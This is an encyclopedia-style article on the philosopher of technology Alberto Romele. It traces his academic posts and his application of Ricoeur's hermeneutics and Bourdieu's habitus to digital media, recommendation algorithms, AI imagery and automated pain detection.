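# Alberto Romele: from Paul Ricoeur's philosophy to the images of artificial intelligence

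## Who is Alberto Romele, and where has he worked?

Alberto Romele is a philosopher of technology who writes about digital media and artificial intelligence. He trained in hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation, and much of his early work was about the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur (1913–2005). His books include *Digital Hermeneutics* (2020) and *Digital Habitus* (2024). He has also written a series of papers on the pictures that publishers, newspapers and public bodies use to illustrate AI. He took his doctorate in Italy and has since held posts in France, Portugal and Germany. He was at Sorbonne Nouvelle University in Paris in October 2024, the most recent date for which there is a firm record.

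Hermeneutics began as rules for reading difficult texts, chiefly scripture, law and the Greek and Roman classics. From the nineteenth century on, philosophers such as Wilhelm Dilthey and Martin Heidegger turned it into a general theory of how people understand actions, history and their own lives as well as books. One of its standard ideas is the hermeneutic circle. A reader needs some notion of the whole book to understand a sentence in it, but gets that notion only from the sentences, so understanding means making a guess, reading on and correcting the guess. Nobody, therefore, reads without prejudices. Romele and his colleagues at the University of Turin apply this point to AI on ERATO, a university website that describes their joint project. They ask why people should demand neutral judgement from machines when people can't be neutral themselves. This is a fair reminder about human judgement,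 but it doesn't settle how much bias a bank or a hospital should accept in a tool it has bought.

Ricoeur matters to Romele partly because he gave explanatory methods a place in interpretation. Dilthey had separated understanding, which he assigned to the humanities, from explanation, which he assigned to the natural sciences. Ricoeur thought each needed the other, and his motto was that one should explain more in order to understand better. Romele used the motto in a talk in Milan, summarised in Fondazione Bassetti's *Immagini e immaginari dell’intelligenza artificiale*. It fits the way he works, since he interprets images and newspaper articles as a philosopher would, and also collects images by the thousand and sorts them with the help of an algorithm.

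### What he means by a technological imaginary

The noun "imaginary" comes from the French *imaginaire*. A technological imaginary consists of the shared expectations, hopes and fears about a technology, carried by texts and images, that help shape its development. Romele's case for studying imaginaries starts from the idea that AI is more than the sum of its material parts. AI needs technical infrastructure, from cloud storage to satellites. It also needs institutions, since laws differ between countries and states compete with one another, and particular social settings where people use it. The last condition is cultural. In the Milan talk, Romele argued that AI "works" today partly because people generally believe it is useful. He described this as a hermeneutic circle between what AI can do and what people think it can do.

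How bold this claim is depends on what "works" means. Expectations affect whether a hospital buys a program that reads X-rays and whether an investor pays for the next version, so Romele's circle is easy to believe for adoption and funding. It is much harder to see for accuracy on a given task, because the program finds a fracture or misses it whatever anyone expects. Expectations can still affect accuracy indirectly, by influencing the funding that pays for better systems.

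In studying imaginaries, Romele draws on Patrice Flichy and Sheila Jasanoff, two scholars of science and technology who treat the symbolic side of a technology as central to innovation. According to Fondazione Bassetti, he thinks Jasanoff's best-known definition concentrates on official documents and on visions that institutions have already made stable. Romele looks instead at what he calls sociotechnical micro-narratives, by which he means any text or image, whole or in fragments, that fixes a belief or an expectation about a new technology. They can appear in films, government reports, scientific articles or comments on social media. This wide definition lets him treat book covers and internet memes as evidence, but it is hard to name anything said or drawn about AI that it would exclude.

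He also distinguishes imaginaries that keep things as they are from imaginaries that open up alternatives. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers and their publications, has a description of *Imaginaires technologiques*, a volume he edited in 2023, that calls the first kind "instituted" and the second "instituting". It gives the slogan "there is no alternative" as an example of the instituted imaginary, which closes off the future. Instituting imaginaries could open it again. The same micro-narrative can in principle serve either purpose, so a scholar has to look at how people use it.

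This interest sets Romele somewhat apart within his own field. Older philosophers of technology, such as Heidegger and the French thinker Jacques Ellul, wrote about Technology in general and mostly feared it. In reaction, many of their successors made what they call an empirical turn, studying particular devices, how engineers build them and what people do with them. In *« Éthique de l'intelligence artificielle » comme signifiant flottant*, an article on how newspapers use the phrase "AI ethics", Romele (2024) accuses this approach of an empiricist bias. He argues that if ethics depended only on a device's material make-up, a fair, robust and transparent algorithm would be ethical, yet companies with the money and skill to build the most robust algorithms often put them to the least ethical uses. He does not want to return to Heidegger's pessimism either. The abstracts on PhilPeople describe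 a third path, which studies actual technologies along with the symbolic setting in which people meet them.

### From Verona to Lille

The fullest list of Romele's posts is one he wrote for *Alberto Romele*, a CEPS page at the University of Minho in Portugal, where he is an associated researcher. The list gives no years, so the order of his early posts is known, but hardly any of their dates are.

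Romele took his doctorate in philosophy at the University of Verona, then held two postdoctoral positions. One was at the Fonds Ricoeur in Paris, the archive and research centre that keeps Ricoeur's papers and working library. The other was at the University of Porto, funded by the Fundação para a Ciência e a Tecnologia (FCT), Portugal's national research foundation. Romele lists his posts from latest to earliest, which would put Paris before Porto, but he mentions these two in a single sentence and they may have overlapped.

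His first professorial post was as assistant professor in contemporary philosophy at the University of Burgundy in Dijon. He then became associate professor of philosophy at the Catholic University of Lille. The subjects of Lille's ethics research laboratory, ETHICS, include technology and transhumanism, the hope of improving human beings by technical means. The argument of *Digital Habitus* also starts with transhumanism, and moves on to technological imaginaries in the first chapter.

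His publications show roughly what he was working on in these years, though not when he moved. *Philosophy of Technology and Digital Hermeneutics*, a list of his papers with their abstracts, includes a 2013 article in the journal *Études Ricoeuriennes / Ricoeur Studies* that applies Ricoeur's account of personal identity to social networking sites. By 2016 he was also publishing with social scientists. One paper from that year, part of a European research programme, drew on interviews with nine European policymakers to examine whether Twitter data could help city planners where official statistics arrive too late or cover too little. Another treated Facebook's "Like" button as a form of gift exchange. This work helps explain how he later came to teach in a department of communication.

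### Tübingen

His next post was in Germany, as a research associate at the International Center for Ethics in the Sciences and Humanities (IZEW) of the University of Tübingen. The centre studies ethical questions that arise in research and in the use of its results. The staff page of Jacqueline Bellon, another researcher there, mentions two of the centre's projects, one on AI tools in higher education and one on robotics.

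Romele was at the IZEW in Tübingen around 2021 and 2022, though the months in which he arrived and left remain uncertain. In 2021 he published an introduction to a volume on Ricoeur and technology with Wessel Reijers and Mark Coeckelbergh. The University of Vienna's record of this text lists Tübingen and the European University Institute as the outside institutions. It does not match institutions to names, but Coeckelbergh belongs to Vienna, and Romele's own account of his career indicates that Tübingen was his. In a chapter published in 2022, Romele describes himself as currently involved, at Tübingen, in a German research ministry project on the automatic detection of pain.

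The CEPS biography dates from this period. In it, Romele writes in the present tense that he is a research associate at the IZEW, and he gives 2020 as the publication date of *Digital Hermeneutics*, so he must have written it around 2020 or later, before he moved to Paris. The biography is reliable about where he had been by then but out of date about where he works now.

### Paris and Turin

According to the biography accompanying his *Digital Habitus* (2024), Romele teaches digital communication at Sorbonne Nouvelle's Institute of Communication and Media and is a research associate in philosophy and ethics of technology at the University of Turin. The book has a 2024 copyright date but was already out in 2023. ERATO's list of project results links to a review of it by Alexei Grinbaum in the 2023 volume of the journal *Techné*. If the biography is as old as the book, Romele had moved to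 Paris by the end of 2023.

Two further records confirm the post. In the article on "AI ethics" in the press, Romele gives his affiliation as Sorbonne Nouvelle and its laboratory IRMÉCCEN, which does research on media, culture and digital communication. This fits the book's biography, because academics at French universities commonly teach in one unit and do their research in another. The article refers to the final version of the European Union's AI Act as approved in March 2024, so he must have finished it after that. The second record is Sorbonne Nouvelle's *Éthique des images de l’Intelligence Artificielle* (2025), the programme of a conference on the ethics of AI images held in Paris on 14 and 15 October 2024. It lists Romele under the university's name, as a speaker and as a coordinator, with Gwenola Wagon, Stéphane Degoutin and Antonio Somaini, of BIAS, a research project and travelling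 seminar on image banks and the effect of algorithms on visual culture.

The Milan talk may be later still. Fondazione Bassetti introduces him as a Sorbonne Nouvelle researcher and dates the talk 14 November but gives no year. Its summary links to the article on "AI ethics", published in 2024, so the talk probably took place in November 2024 or 2025.

According to ERATO, Romele and the Turin philosopher Graziano Lingua were principal investigators of a project on images of AI and the ethics of science communication. The project ran from 19 December 2022 to 19 December 2024, with a budget of 150,000 euros from the University of Turin and Sorbonne Nouvelle as its partner. It is unclear whether Romele's association with Turin continued after the project ended.

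Romele's present post is thus at Sorbonne Nouvelle, though the last confirmed date for it is October 2024. His rank there is less certain, because the book's biography uses only the verb "teaches", and the title "associate professor" in older biographies refers to his post at Lille.

### The people he works with

In 2016 Romele and his co-authors published a paper in the journal *Azimuth* on the difference between a philosopher and a mere researcher in philosophy. They argued that nobody becomes a philosopher without universities, departments, funding, colleagues, editors and journals, and they used a bibliographic database to trace such a network around Ricoeur. Romele's own network is fairly easy to trace from his publications, and its changes closely match his changes of subject.

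The oldest strand concerns Ricoeur and interpretation. Romele, Reijers and Coeckelbergh edited *Interpreting Technology*, which applies Ricoeur's philosophy to the ethics and philosophy of technology. (PhilPeople dates the volume to 2017, but the publisher's biography of Romele and Vienna's record of the introduction both give 2021.) In 2018 he and Enrico Terrone edited *Towards a Philosophy of Digital Media*, whose main theme is digital media as a means of recording, an interest they shared. With Marta Severo and Paolo Furia, he wrote a 2020 article in *AI and Society* that maps approaches to digital hermeneutics.

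Severo and Furia both joined him in studying images. Severo worked with him on how pictures of AI function in science communication, first in a 2023 French article and then in an experimental study of how they affect viewers. Furia worked with him on images of the city, and in 2024 they wrote about how stock photographs, the ready-made pictures that agencies license for a fee, affect people's sense of landscape. Lingua, his partner in the Turin project, also wrote with him on the sociologist Bruno Latour and the philosophy of technology.

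A third group of papers deals with the body. With Wulf Loh and others, Romele wrote a 2025 article about automated pain recognition outside hospitals, for instance in workplace health schemes and insurance. The subject goes back to his time in Tübingen, so the article's date doesn't imply that he returned there. Nicola Liberati of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who spoke at the same Milan workshop, wrote with Romele and Stéphanie Gauttier about digital technology, pleasure and pain, also in 2025.

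## How did he carry Ricoeur's philosophy over to digital technology?

Romele's first book, published in Italian in 2013, criticized the tradition he had trained in. It is a study of Augustine's phrase *verbum in corde*, "the word in the heart", and its subtitle refers to the powerlessness of hermeneutics. In the same year he co-edited *Paul Ricœur: Intersezioni*, an issue of the journal *Lo Sguardo*. Paolo Furia, then a doctoral student in Turin and later Romele's co-author, reviewed the book in *Alberto Romele, L’expérience du verbum in corde, ou l’impuissance de l’herméneutique* (Furia, 2014). He explains that, for Augustine, God places truth inside each person by grace, as an inner word that no spoken language fully expresses. Readers of the Bible therefore need sound methods to get the letter of the text right, but they grasp its spirit only if grace helps them.

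Jean Grondin had argued that Hans-Georg Gadamer, the author of *Truth and Method* (1960) and the leading figure in twentieth-century hermeneutics, owed more to this doctrine than people usually admit. Romele agreed but thought the debt did harm. He saw interpretation as something people do freely, but if truth arrives from outside as a gift, the interpreter can only listen. He found the same problem in Heidegger's later work, where being happens to people much as grace does. Ricoeur was a harder case, because he accepted his Christian sources openly and still gave method a place. Romele divided Ricoeur's work into a phase about symbols, a phase about stories, which people actively put together, and a phase about gift and forgiveness, where meaning again comes from someone else. In his view, Ricoeur never reconciled the gift with the method. Romele opted for a "small hermeneutics" in which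 only people, not things, speak, so people keep their freedom but give up any outside guarantee that they are right.

Furia was not persuaded. He asked what becomes of facts if meaning is purely human. He also pointed out that Ricoeur called a finished account of being a "promised land", which leaves interpreters free to disagree. Furia seems to have the stronger reading of Ricoeur, since interpreters still have plenty to do if nobody reaches the final truth. His question about facts mattered more for Romele's later work. Within a few years Romele was writing about machines that interpret, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that only people speak.

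### The ideas he took from Ricoeur

Romele soon found more to use in Ricoeur than the book suggests. While at Porto, he wrote *Digital Traceability and the Right to be Forgotten*, an article about the European court ruling that lets people ask search engines to remove results for their names. In it, he attributes to Ricoeur an unexpected "love for technology", because Ricoeur cared about the outward forms that thought takes, such as signs, texts and methods.

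One idea Romele borrowed from Ricoeur is distanciation, the separation of a written text from its author's intentions and its first audience. A writer, unlike a speaker, cannot correct someone who misunderstands. Ricoeur considered this distance a benefit because readers can analyse how the text works and then apply it to their own lives, a step he called appropriation.

He also borrowed Ricoeur's theory of narrative, which adapts two terms from Aristotle's *Poetics*: *mimesis*, the representation of action, and *mythos*, the plot that puts actions in order. Ricoeur divided mimesis into three stages. Suppose a woman explains how she came to leave her job. Before she begins, her listeners can already tell resigning from a mere movement of the hand, they know the customs of working life, and they have a sense of before and after. Ricoeur called this prefiguration. In configuration, she picks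 out a quarrel, a missed promotion and a chance phone call and makes them into one story. In refiguration, her listeners take the story back into their own lives, and perhaps wonder whether they should resign too. (Ricoeur set this out in the first volume of *Time and Narrative*, not the last, as Romele has it.)

Ricoeur located the productive imagination in configuration. Kant had used that term for the faculty that joins what the senses supply to the concepts of the understanding, and had described how it works as an art hidden in the depths of the soul. Ricoeur thought it worked in the open, in symbols, metaphors and stories. He also did not think it created anything from nothing. In a 1985 radio debate, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis defended the possibility of absolute novelty in history, and Ricoeur replied that people only ever disrupt an existing order and rearrange it.

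Ricoeur also extended his account of imagination to whole societies, describing ideology and utopia as the two poles of the social imaginary. Ideology gives a group a shared picture of itself and justifies its authorities, though it can come to distort reality. Utopia lets people look at the present from a "nowhere" and see that power could be arranged differently, though it can become mere escape. Romele's contrast between instituted and instituting imaginaries resembles this pair, but the terms are Castoriadis's. Romele relied on narrative for his account of software.

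### From plots to software

Several philosophers of digital media, including Maurizio Ferraris, hold that the real novelty of these media is recording, which makes them a kind of memory. In *Imaginative Machines*, Romele (2017) proposes imagination instead of memory. The journal *Techné* accepted the article in April 2017 and, according to the University of Turin's record, printed it in 2018.

Romele first argues that imagination can take place outside the head. Andy Clark and David Chalmers had argued that a mind can extend into its surroundings, and gave the example of Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who relies on a notebook. Romele finds the example one-sided, because the notebook contains only what Otto wrote in his lucid moments, whereas a computer does some of the combining itself. To justify going beyond language, he draws on Ricoeur, who had applied the three stages to architecture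 and compared metaphors to scientific models, which include scale models of ships.

Romele next applies Ricoeur's concept of mimesis to software, which can act on the world only through representations of it. An electrical appliance or a farm animal, for example, can't join the internet without an address. The media scholar Marianne van den Boomen had noted that desktop icons have two functions. An envelope icon means "mail" to the user by convention, and it also points to code that the machine can run. Romele sees here the same movement as in Ricoeur, a step back from the world followed by a return to it.

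For mythos, Romele draws on the media theorist Lev Manovich, who defined a software medium as a data structure plus a set of algorithms. Romele compares the database to Kant's sensibility, which supplies the material, and the algorithm to the understanding, which orders it. He adapts a famous line from Kant: "algorithms without database are empty, database without algorithms are blind". An Instagram filter works this way on a collection of pixels, and Google's PageRank does so on the web. Facebook's Year in Review selects a user's photographs and arranges them as the story of a year.

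He calls this machine counterpart of imagination "emagination". He argues both that people now do much of their imagining with and through digital machines, and that software, which is easier to inspect than the soul, can help explain an obscure human faculty. Romele presents this as an analogy and warns against treating the mind as a computer. In his account, digital imagination lagged behind the human kind on the early web, because people's online life stories consisted of what they chose to type in. Social media brought the two roughly level. With big data the machines have moved ahead, because they find patterns in more material than anyone could perceive. He accepts that their predictions are not always good, and mentions the disappointment over Google Flu Trends, which tried to track influenza from search data.

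Among Romele's examples, Year in Review produces something like a plot, but sorting a column of figures does not. Romele lists three differences between narrative and big data. The data lose their original context, the algorithms find correlations instead of plots or causes, and the results apply to everyone who fits a profile, not to one person. The second difference damages the comparison most, because the comparison was about plot. In 2017 he described the algorithm as giving data a "spatiotemporal" coherence, but Romele (2022), in *L’ermeneutica digitale si dice in molti modi*, weakens the analogy further by calling that coherence more spatial than temporal. Ricoeur's plot orders events in time, so little of it remains when the coherence is mainly spatial.

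Two reviewers of the book in which the argument reappears disagree about it. In *Review of Digital hermeneutics by Alberto Romele*, Eddo Evink (2020) of the University of Groningen finds the analogy between narrative and digital imagination less convincing than the rest, and observes that Romele suggests the likeness between databases and plotted events without explaining it. He prefers to say that digital imagination differs from human imagination and outperforms it in some respects. D'Alessandris (2020), in *Alberto Romele, Digital Hermeneutics*, is more sympathetic and stresses that mimesis here has two sides, the designer's and the reader's. On her reading, the user supplies the material of Year in Review and the program puts it in order in time. This makes the claim easier to accept, but it also means that the machine is helping to tell someone else's story. Refiguration is even harder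 to find in software, because Ricoeur's reader judges the characters in a story and ends up judging his own life, while a recommendation system adjusts to what people click.

### Citations, gifts and tweets

While he was developing this theory, Romele was also working with data, mostly alongside Marta Severo. *From Philosopher to Network* (Romele and Severo 2016), their study of what makes someone a philosopher, started with articles about Ricoeur in the bibliographic database Scopus and then extended the search to the web. One of its maps links authors who are cited in the same articles, leaving out Ricoeur himself and anyone with fewer than ten citations. Romele and Severo offered their network as a less romantic but more authentic version of Ricoeur's "world of the text", the possible world that a work opens to its reader. The map is good evidence of who keeps Ricoeur's work in circulation,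 but calling it more authentic is a stretch, because it can't show what a reader finds in that work.

In *The Economy of the Digital Gift* (2016), Romele and Severo rejected the hope that online sharing offers an alternative to the market. They argued that gifts are a way for people to recognise one another and have nothing to do with exchanging goods. A "Like" on Facebook or a mention on Twitter can also be a way to recognise someone. But the companies that run the sites make money from the same clicks, so recognition and the market are constantly mixed.

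Romele's most useful application of Ricoeur is in *Digital Hermeneutics* (Romele, Severo and Furia 2018, in print 2020), an article that shares its main title with his book. It examines 70 publications that used Twitter to study political opinion, and treats the collection of tweets as prefiguration, the choice of method as configuration and the interpretation of the results as refiguration. Some researchers had counted the tweets that named a candidate, which makes opinion a sum of preferences, as in a poll. Others had analysed the wording of tweets to find individuals' attitudes. A third group had traced retweets and followers, and treated opinion as something that committed people pass on to others.

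According to Romele and colleagues, none of the researchers argued for the assumption that tweets are equivalent to opinions. The idea of opinion that seemed to emerge from the studies had already influenced which data the researchers collected. This is a hermeneutic circle in practice, and the point is a good one, because a team that saved only the number of tweets can't later study who influenced whom. A careful sociologist could make the same criticism without Ricoeur, though. Romele and colleagues come close to admitting this when they write that if digital hermeneutics stopped at such warnings about context, it would be little more than an improved version of a method that the sociologists Noortje Marres and Carolin Gerlitz had already proposed.

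### "The virtual never ended"

Romele combined these ideas in the book *Digital Hermeneutics*. Sources date it to 2019 or 2020, and Romele himself has used both years. A bookseller lists the e-book's release date as October 2019.

The first half defends the claim that "the virtual never ended". In the 1990s many writers treated the virtual as a world separate from the real one. Later theorists said this separation was over, since people now live online and offline at once and researchers can study society through its digital traces. Romele agrees that the virtual and the real are entangled but insists that they never coincide. A digital record always stands at some distance from what it records, which is an example of Ricoeur's distanciation. Evink finds the slogan somewhat confusing. It is easy to misread as a defence of cyberspace, but Romele is criticising the belief that data show the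 world as it is.

One opponent is Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who defines information as data that are meaningful and true. Romele objects that data mean something only to a receiver in a context, so meaning can't be built into the information beforehand. Evink remarks that this won't surprise anyone trained in hermeneutics, but he finds the choice of Bruno Latour as the other opponent more unexpected. Latour became known for showing how instruments and institutions help to produce scientific facts, yet he wrote of digital traces as if they let researchers follow society directly. Romele applies Latour's own approach to these traces, asking about the cables, software and methods that produce them. D'Alessandris expresses the objection by saying that a mirror is always also a filter.

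Romele therefore prefers to speak of traces. A hunter who finds a footprint has good evidence that an animal passed, but still has to work out which animal and when. Romele claims no more than this for digital data, and this is the part of his theory that holds up best. It gives researchers reason both to use such data and to distrust them, and it doesn't depend on whether software has an imagination. Its weakness is its generality. Evink wanted the method developed further, and D'Alessandris, who praises the "third path" between demonising and glorifying the digital, says that particular technologies still need much more thought. She suggests a link with "carnal hermeneutics", Richard Kearney's study of the body as an interpreter, and gives Google Glass as a possible case. Michele Bonazzi reviewed the book in Italy in 2024.

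### Five senses of digital hermeneutics, and whether machines interpret

By the time of his 2022 overview, which he signed as a researcher in moral philosophy at Turin, Romele distinguished five senses of "digital hermeneutics". The first three come from the book:

- The deconstructive sense is a criticism of older hermeneutics, which treated language as the only go-between linking people and the world. Even Ricoeur, for all his interest in writing, took the printed book as his model and paid little attention to the materials that carry meaning.
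- The epistemological sense concerns what people can know through digital data, as in the study of tweets.
- The ontological sense concerns the part machines play in human interpretation, and whether they interpret as well.
- The hermeneutics of the subject deals with what algorithms do to people's understanding of themselves, and leads to his idea of digital habitus.
- The cultural sense covers the views of the world that a society expresses in its technology and in pictures of it. His work on AI images belongs here.

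A list this wide could make the term "digital hermeneutics" cover any thoughtful study of computers. Romele accepts the breadth and suggests that digital hermeneutics may be a large research programme rather than a discipline.

For the ontological sense, *Towards a Posthuman Hermeneutics* (Romele, 2019) sets out three possible positions on whether machines interpret. At level zero, interpretation separates humans from machines. Hubert Dreyfus, the best-known philosophical critic of early AI, held a view of this kind, arguing that nothing matters to a computer because it has no body, needs or concerns. At level one, interpretation results from people and machines acting together. At level two, which Romele describes as still emerging, the question is whether some machines interpret on their own.

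Romele approaches level two by taking a more modest view of human beings. The anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss contrasted the engineer, who designs tools and materials for each project, with the *bricoleur*, who makes do with whatever is at hand. Jacques Derrida replied that the engineer is a myth, since nobody invents a language from scratch. Romele agrees, and illustrates the point with his father's garage, which is too full to fit the car. He says he can't hang a picture, but that he tinkers with words and ideas in the same way.

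Romele argues that how new something seems depends on what the observer knows. He imagines a gallery showing a sculpture of Donald Trump struck down by a meteorite. Alice, who follows politics, finds it fresh and funny. Arturo knows Maurizio Cattelan's 1999 work showing Pope John Paul II in the same position, and sees a poor imitation. Facebook's automatic videos likewise looked personal at first, but mechanical once people had seen a few. Humans would have no imagination if it meant creating from nothing, and if it means recombining what exists, some machines may have it too. Romele deliberately leaves the question open.

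The argument works against anyone who thinks originality separates people from machines. A footnote on ChatGPT shows that Romele saw language models as fulfilling what automated journalism had promised in 2018, and they do make the old boundary harder to defend. But Dreyfus's objection was that machines have nothing at stake, not that they lack originality, and a machine could recombine brilliantly with nothing at stake. Romele concedes in a note to the *Techné* article that he has left out feelings and moods and that they might mark a difference machines can't overcome. Until he deals with them, he has a good case that machines take part in interpretation but a much weaker one that they interpret by themselves.

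Other writers have since taken up the question. Raj (2024), in *Digital hermeneutics*, uses the phrase "interpretational machines" and describes technology as an active interpreter. Demichelis (2024), in *The Hermeneutic Turn of AI*, also sees a parallel between deep learning and hermeneutics, but uses it to demystify the idea of a human-like AI.

### Ricoeur among the philosophers of technology

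*Interpreting Technology*, which Romele co-edited in 2021, made Ricoeur's work a resource for others in the philosophy of technology. According to the book's description on PhilPeople, Ricoeur had only a minor influence on the field until recently. The volume extends his critical hermeneutics to the ethical and political effects of technologies on everyday life, and to worldwide systems such as the internet.

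Eight years earlier Romele had concluded that Ricoeur's philosophy ended in a paradox it could not resolve. He hasn't withdrawn that criticism, and in *Digital Hermeneutics* he still calls for a "minor and pragmatic hermeneutics". But he kept Ricoeur's habit of working through methods and materials before drawing conclusions about human existence. In the 2022 overview, Romele says digital hermeneutics should study how a device works, the people and institutions around it, and the culture that gives it meaning, without ranking any of these above the others.

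## What does he say AI systems do to people's understanding of themselves?

In *Digital Hermeneutics*, Romele argued that people are creatures of habit and therefore resemble algorithms more than philosophers like to admit. He was cheerful about this at the time. After finishing the book, he decided he had overlooked that algorithms can exploit people's habits and make people even more habitual. He developed this idea in two articles from 2020 and then in *Digital Habitus*, published in July 2023.

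### Habits and promises

Habitus is a term used by the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1930–2002) for the lasting dispositions people acquire from their social position. He used it to explain why members of a class act alike although nobody coordinates them. Families and schools pass the habitus on, and it affects the body as well as the mind. An old villager told Bourdieu that peasants used to walk with bowed legs and bent arms, like a man with a scythe. The habitus also affects what people want, so they mostly come to desire what someone in their position can get.

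Ricoeur held that people are who they are partly through the stories they and others tell about them, an idea he called narrative identity. He distinguished two ways a person stays the same over time. One is sameness, which is a matter of character, the settled traits by which others recognise someone. The other is selfhood, which shows in keeping one's word, as when a woman visits a friend because she promised to, even though she no longer feels like going. The story of her life connects her habits with her promises. She doesn't control that story alone, since her family and friends tell versions of it too, and she borrows from novels and films.

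In *Digital Hermeneutics as Hermeneutics of the Self*, Romele reads Ricoeur's sameness as very close to Bourdieu's habitus. Unlike Ricoeur, Bourdieu thought selfhood was an illusion and that people's accounts of their own lives impose an artificial meaning on those lives. Romele thinks this neglects an important part of a person, so he sides with Ricoeur about people. But he thinks Bourdieu better describes digital systems, which record what people habitually do and make no use of what they have promised.

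He describes this as a change of direction. Early writers about the web expected it to give individuals more power over their identities, but website owners later learned to make money from data about users. He follows the media scholar John Cheney-Lippold in dating the change to April 2007, when Google bought the advertising company DoubleClick for $3.1 billion. A single date oversimplifies the change, because Amazon was already recommending books based on other customers' purchases in the 1990s.

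### Personalization without personality

In *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality*, Romele and Rodighiero (2020) call algorithms of this kind "habitus machines". They take the word "personality" from the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, who used it to mean the style that gives one person's life its coherence. A personalised service breaks someone's activity up into tastes and tendencies and groups these with other people's, so the result suits the user but leaves out that style.

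Romele takes his examples from his daily life. In the mornings he writes to Spotify playlists so similar to the music he already knows that he hardly notices them. A service like this typically logs what he plays, finds listeners with overlapping histories, and offers him songs that they play and he hasn't heard. Whatever he plays next is added to the data. On one sleepless night, he looked up the right-wing candidates in a French election. Google recorded the search but not his reason for it, and because of that search, Google News sometimes shows him the conservative newspaper *Le Figaro*.

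Romele and Rodighiero accept that digital categories are much finer than Bourdieu's social classes and that companies revise them constantly, but they deny that this gives people more freedom. The finer the sorting, the less a company needs to ask people to account for themselves, and constant revision ties people to their present and expected behaviour.

The word "classes" is a little misleading here, because many recommendation systems compute a separate profile for each user instead of assigning users to groups. But every profile uses the same set of measurements, and the system learns how to interpret them from everybody's behaviour. So the claim holds in a weaker form, which is that these systems describe each person only in terms that could apply to someone else.

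Romele and Rodighiero also looked for visual evidence. Bourdieu had used correspondence analysis, a statistical method that turns a large table of survey answers into a map where tastes that go together appear close together. Researchers around Bruno Latour preferred network diagrams, with lines joining particular people, articles and institutions. Romele and Rodighiero compared both with maps made by two machine-learning methods, t-SNE and UMAP, and found that these look like Bourdieu's, with scattered dots and no lines. This is weak evidence, because UMAP starts by linking each item to its nearest neighbours in a network and only leaves the lines out of the map, and because each dot usually stands for a single item, not a class. A better reason to think of Bourdieu is that such methods group people whose data are similar, whether or not they have ever met.

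### Tinder

The dating app Tinder is Romele's most detailed case. Company insiders called its measure of each user's desirability an "Elo score", after the rating system in chess, and the app tended to match people with similar scores. This is close to Bourdieu's point about desire, since users mostly saw the people they had a chance with. In 2019 Tinder said it no longer relied on the score. Romele repeats a journalist's guess that the company had switched to something like the Gale–Shapley algorithm, a procedure for pairing people from their ranked preferences. But the journalist describes ordinary collaborative filtering, in which the app suggests profiles that people with similar taste have liked. Unlike an Elo score, which ranks people much as a class system does, collaborative filtering needn't rank anyone, though it can still reproduce social divisions if people's tastes already follow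 them.

Romele also discusses David Myles and Martin Blais's 2021 study of websites where self-styled experts sell advice about "hacking" Tinder. The experts tell users to improve their photographs, open the app every day and be consistent about whom they like. Users who follow this advice change their own behaviour to suit the system, whereas hacking normally means making a system do something its owner didn't intend.

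Romele calls this an "anti-hermeneutics of the self". In the ordinary hermeneutic circle, readers correct their first guess about a text as they read on, whereas here people adjust themselves until the system's guess about them comes true. He overstates how closed the circle is, because a recommendation system does correct its guesses when people ignore them. But it corrects them towards what people click on, which may not be what they would say they wanted.

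### The three theses of *Digital Habitus*

The book's first thesis is that digital systems are habitus machines, which offer increasingly personal services while remaining indifferent to the person. The second is his familiar claim that AI also owes its power to technological imaginaries. Romele compares AI's power with that of sacraments, which theologians debated in the thirteenth century. Some thought a sacrament worked like a medicinal plant, through a power of its own. Others thought it worked more like a judge's sentence, which doesn't physically imprison anyone but is needed before anyone can be imprisoned. Romele thinks AI works in both ways at once.

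The third thesis develops his criticism of the empirical turn. Heidegger claimed that modern technology makes everything appear as a stock of resources ready for use. Philosophers of the empirical turn objected that this idea is too general to distinguish a cigarette lighter from a hydroelectric dam. Romele accepts the objection, but thinks these philosophers then focused so closely on individual devices that they overlooked the symbolic conditions under which devices have their effects. He borrows an argument about language from Bourdieu. The words "I sentence you" have force because a court has given the speaker authority, and Romele thinks technologies similarly get some of their power from the standing people give them.

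Romele mainly criticizes postphenomenology, an approach founded by the American philosopher Don Ihde that studies how devices change people's access to the world, as a thermometer turns warmth into a number. He finds its descriptions flat because they leave out the surrounding culture. But he notes that Ihde's *Technology and the Lifeworld* (1990) has a chapter called "Cultural Hermeneutics", so his criticism is of what Ihde's followers chose to study. He also warns that an approach like his own can treat social symbols as the final explanation of everything, and says they are only one dimension among several.

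*The datafication of the worldview* (2023; abstract on PhilPeople) offers a method for studying this symbolic side. It adapts three levels of interpretation from the art historian Erwin Panofsky, who used the example of a man lifting his hat. An observer first sees the movement, then recognises a polite greeting, and finally asks what the gesture reveals about the outlook of the man's period. For a fitness watch, the levels might be a lit number on a wrist, a count of steps, and a view of the body as something to be counted. The paper concentrates on the third level and on big data and AI. That level is the hardest to check, because almost any device can seem to express the spirit of its age. Panofsky wanted interpreters to compare their reading with many other documents from the same period.

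Bourdieu took part of his idea of habitus from Panofsky, whose book on Gothic architecture and scholasticism he translated in 1967. Romele uses "digital habitus" in both men's senses, for the way machines classify people and for a whole culture's confidence in AI. The first could exist without the second, since people might distrust a system that still decides what they see.

### Measuring pain with a phone

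Romele had a chance to study both the technology and its authority in LOUISA, a pain-detection project he worked on at Tübingen. The project aimed to build an app for phones and smartwatches that would detect pain from movements of the face and body and from the electrical activity of muscles. He explains what worried him about such systems in a chapter of *Von Menschen und Maschinen* (Gerlek, Kissler and colleagues, 2022).

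Romele, drawing on Wittgenstein, thinks pain is less private than Virginia Woolf suggested when she complained that English can express Hamlet's thoughts but has no words for a headache. People learn the word "pain" by hearing others use it when they wince or limp, and the way they talk about pain becomes part of what it is for them. Romele doesn't object to measuring pain as such. He admires the McGill Pain Questionnaire, which asks patients to choose from lists of adjectives and metaphors, and he notes that it has been hard to translate into languages such as Arabic.

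Romele fears that automatic pain detection will make doctors and others too confident in bodily clues, so that they trust a twitch of the face over anything the patient says. He draws on the historian Carlo Ginzburg's account of knowledge from clues. For example, the nineteenth-century critic Giovanni Morelli identified painters by how they painted ear lobes and fingernails, details that a copyist was likely to neglect. Such clues call for the same modesty as digital traces. Some of the clues are also doubtful. Romele cites Kate Crawford, a critic of the AI industry, who disputes both that there is a small set of universal emotions and that faces reliably reveal them.

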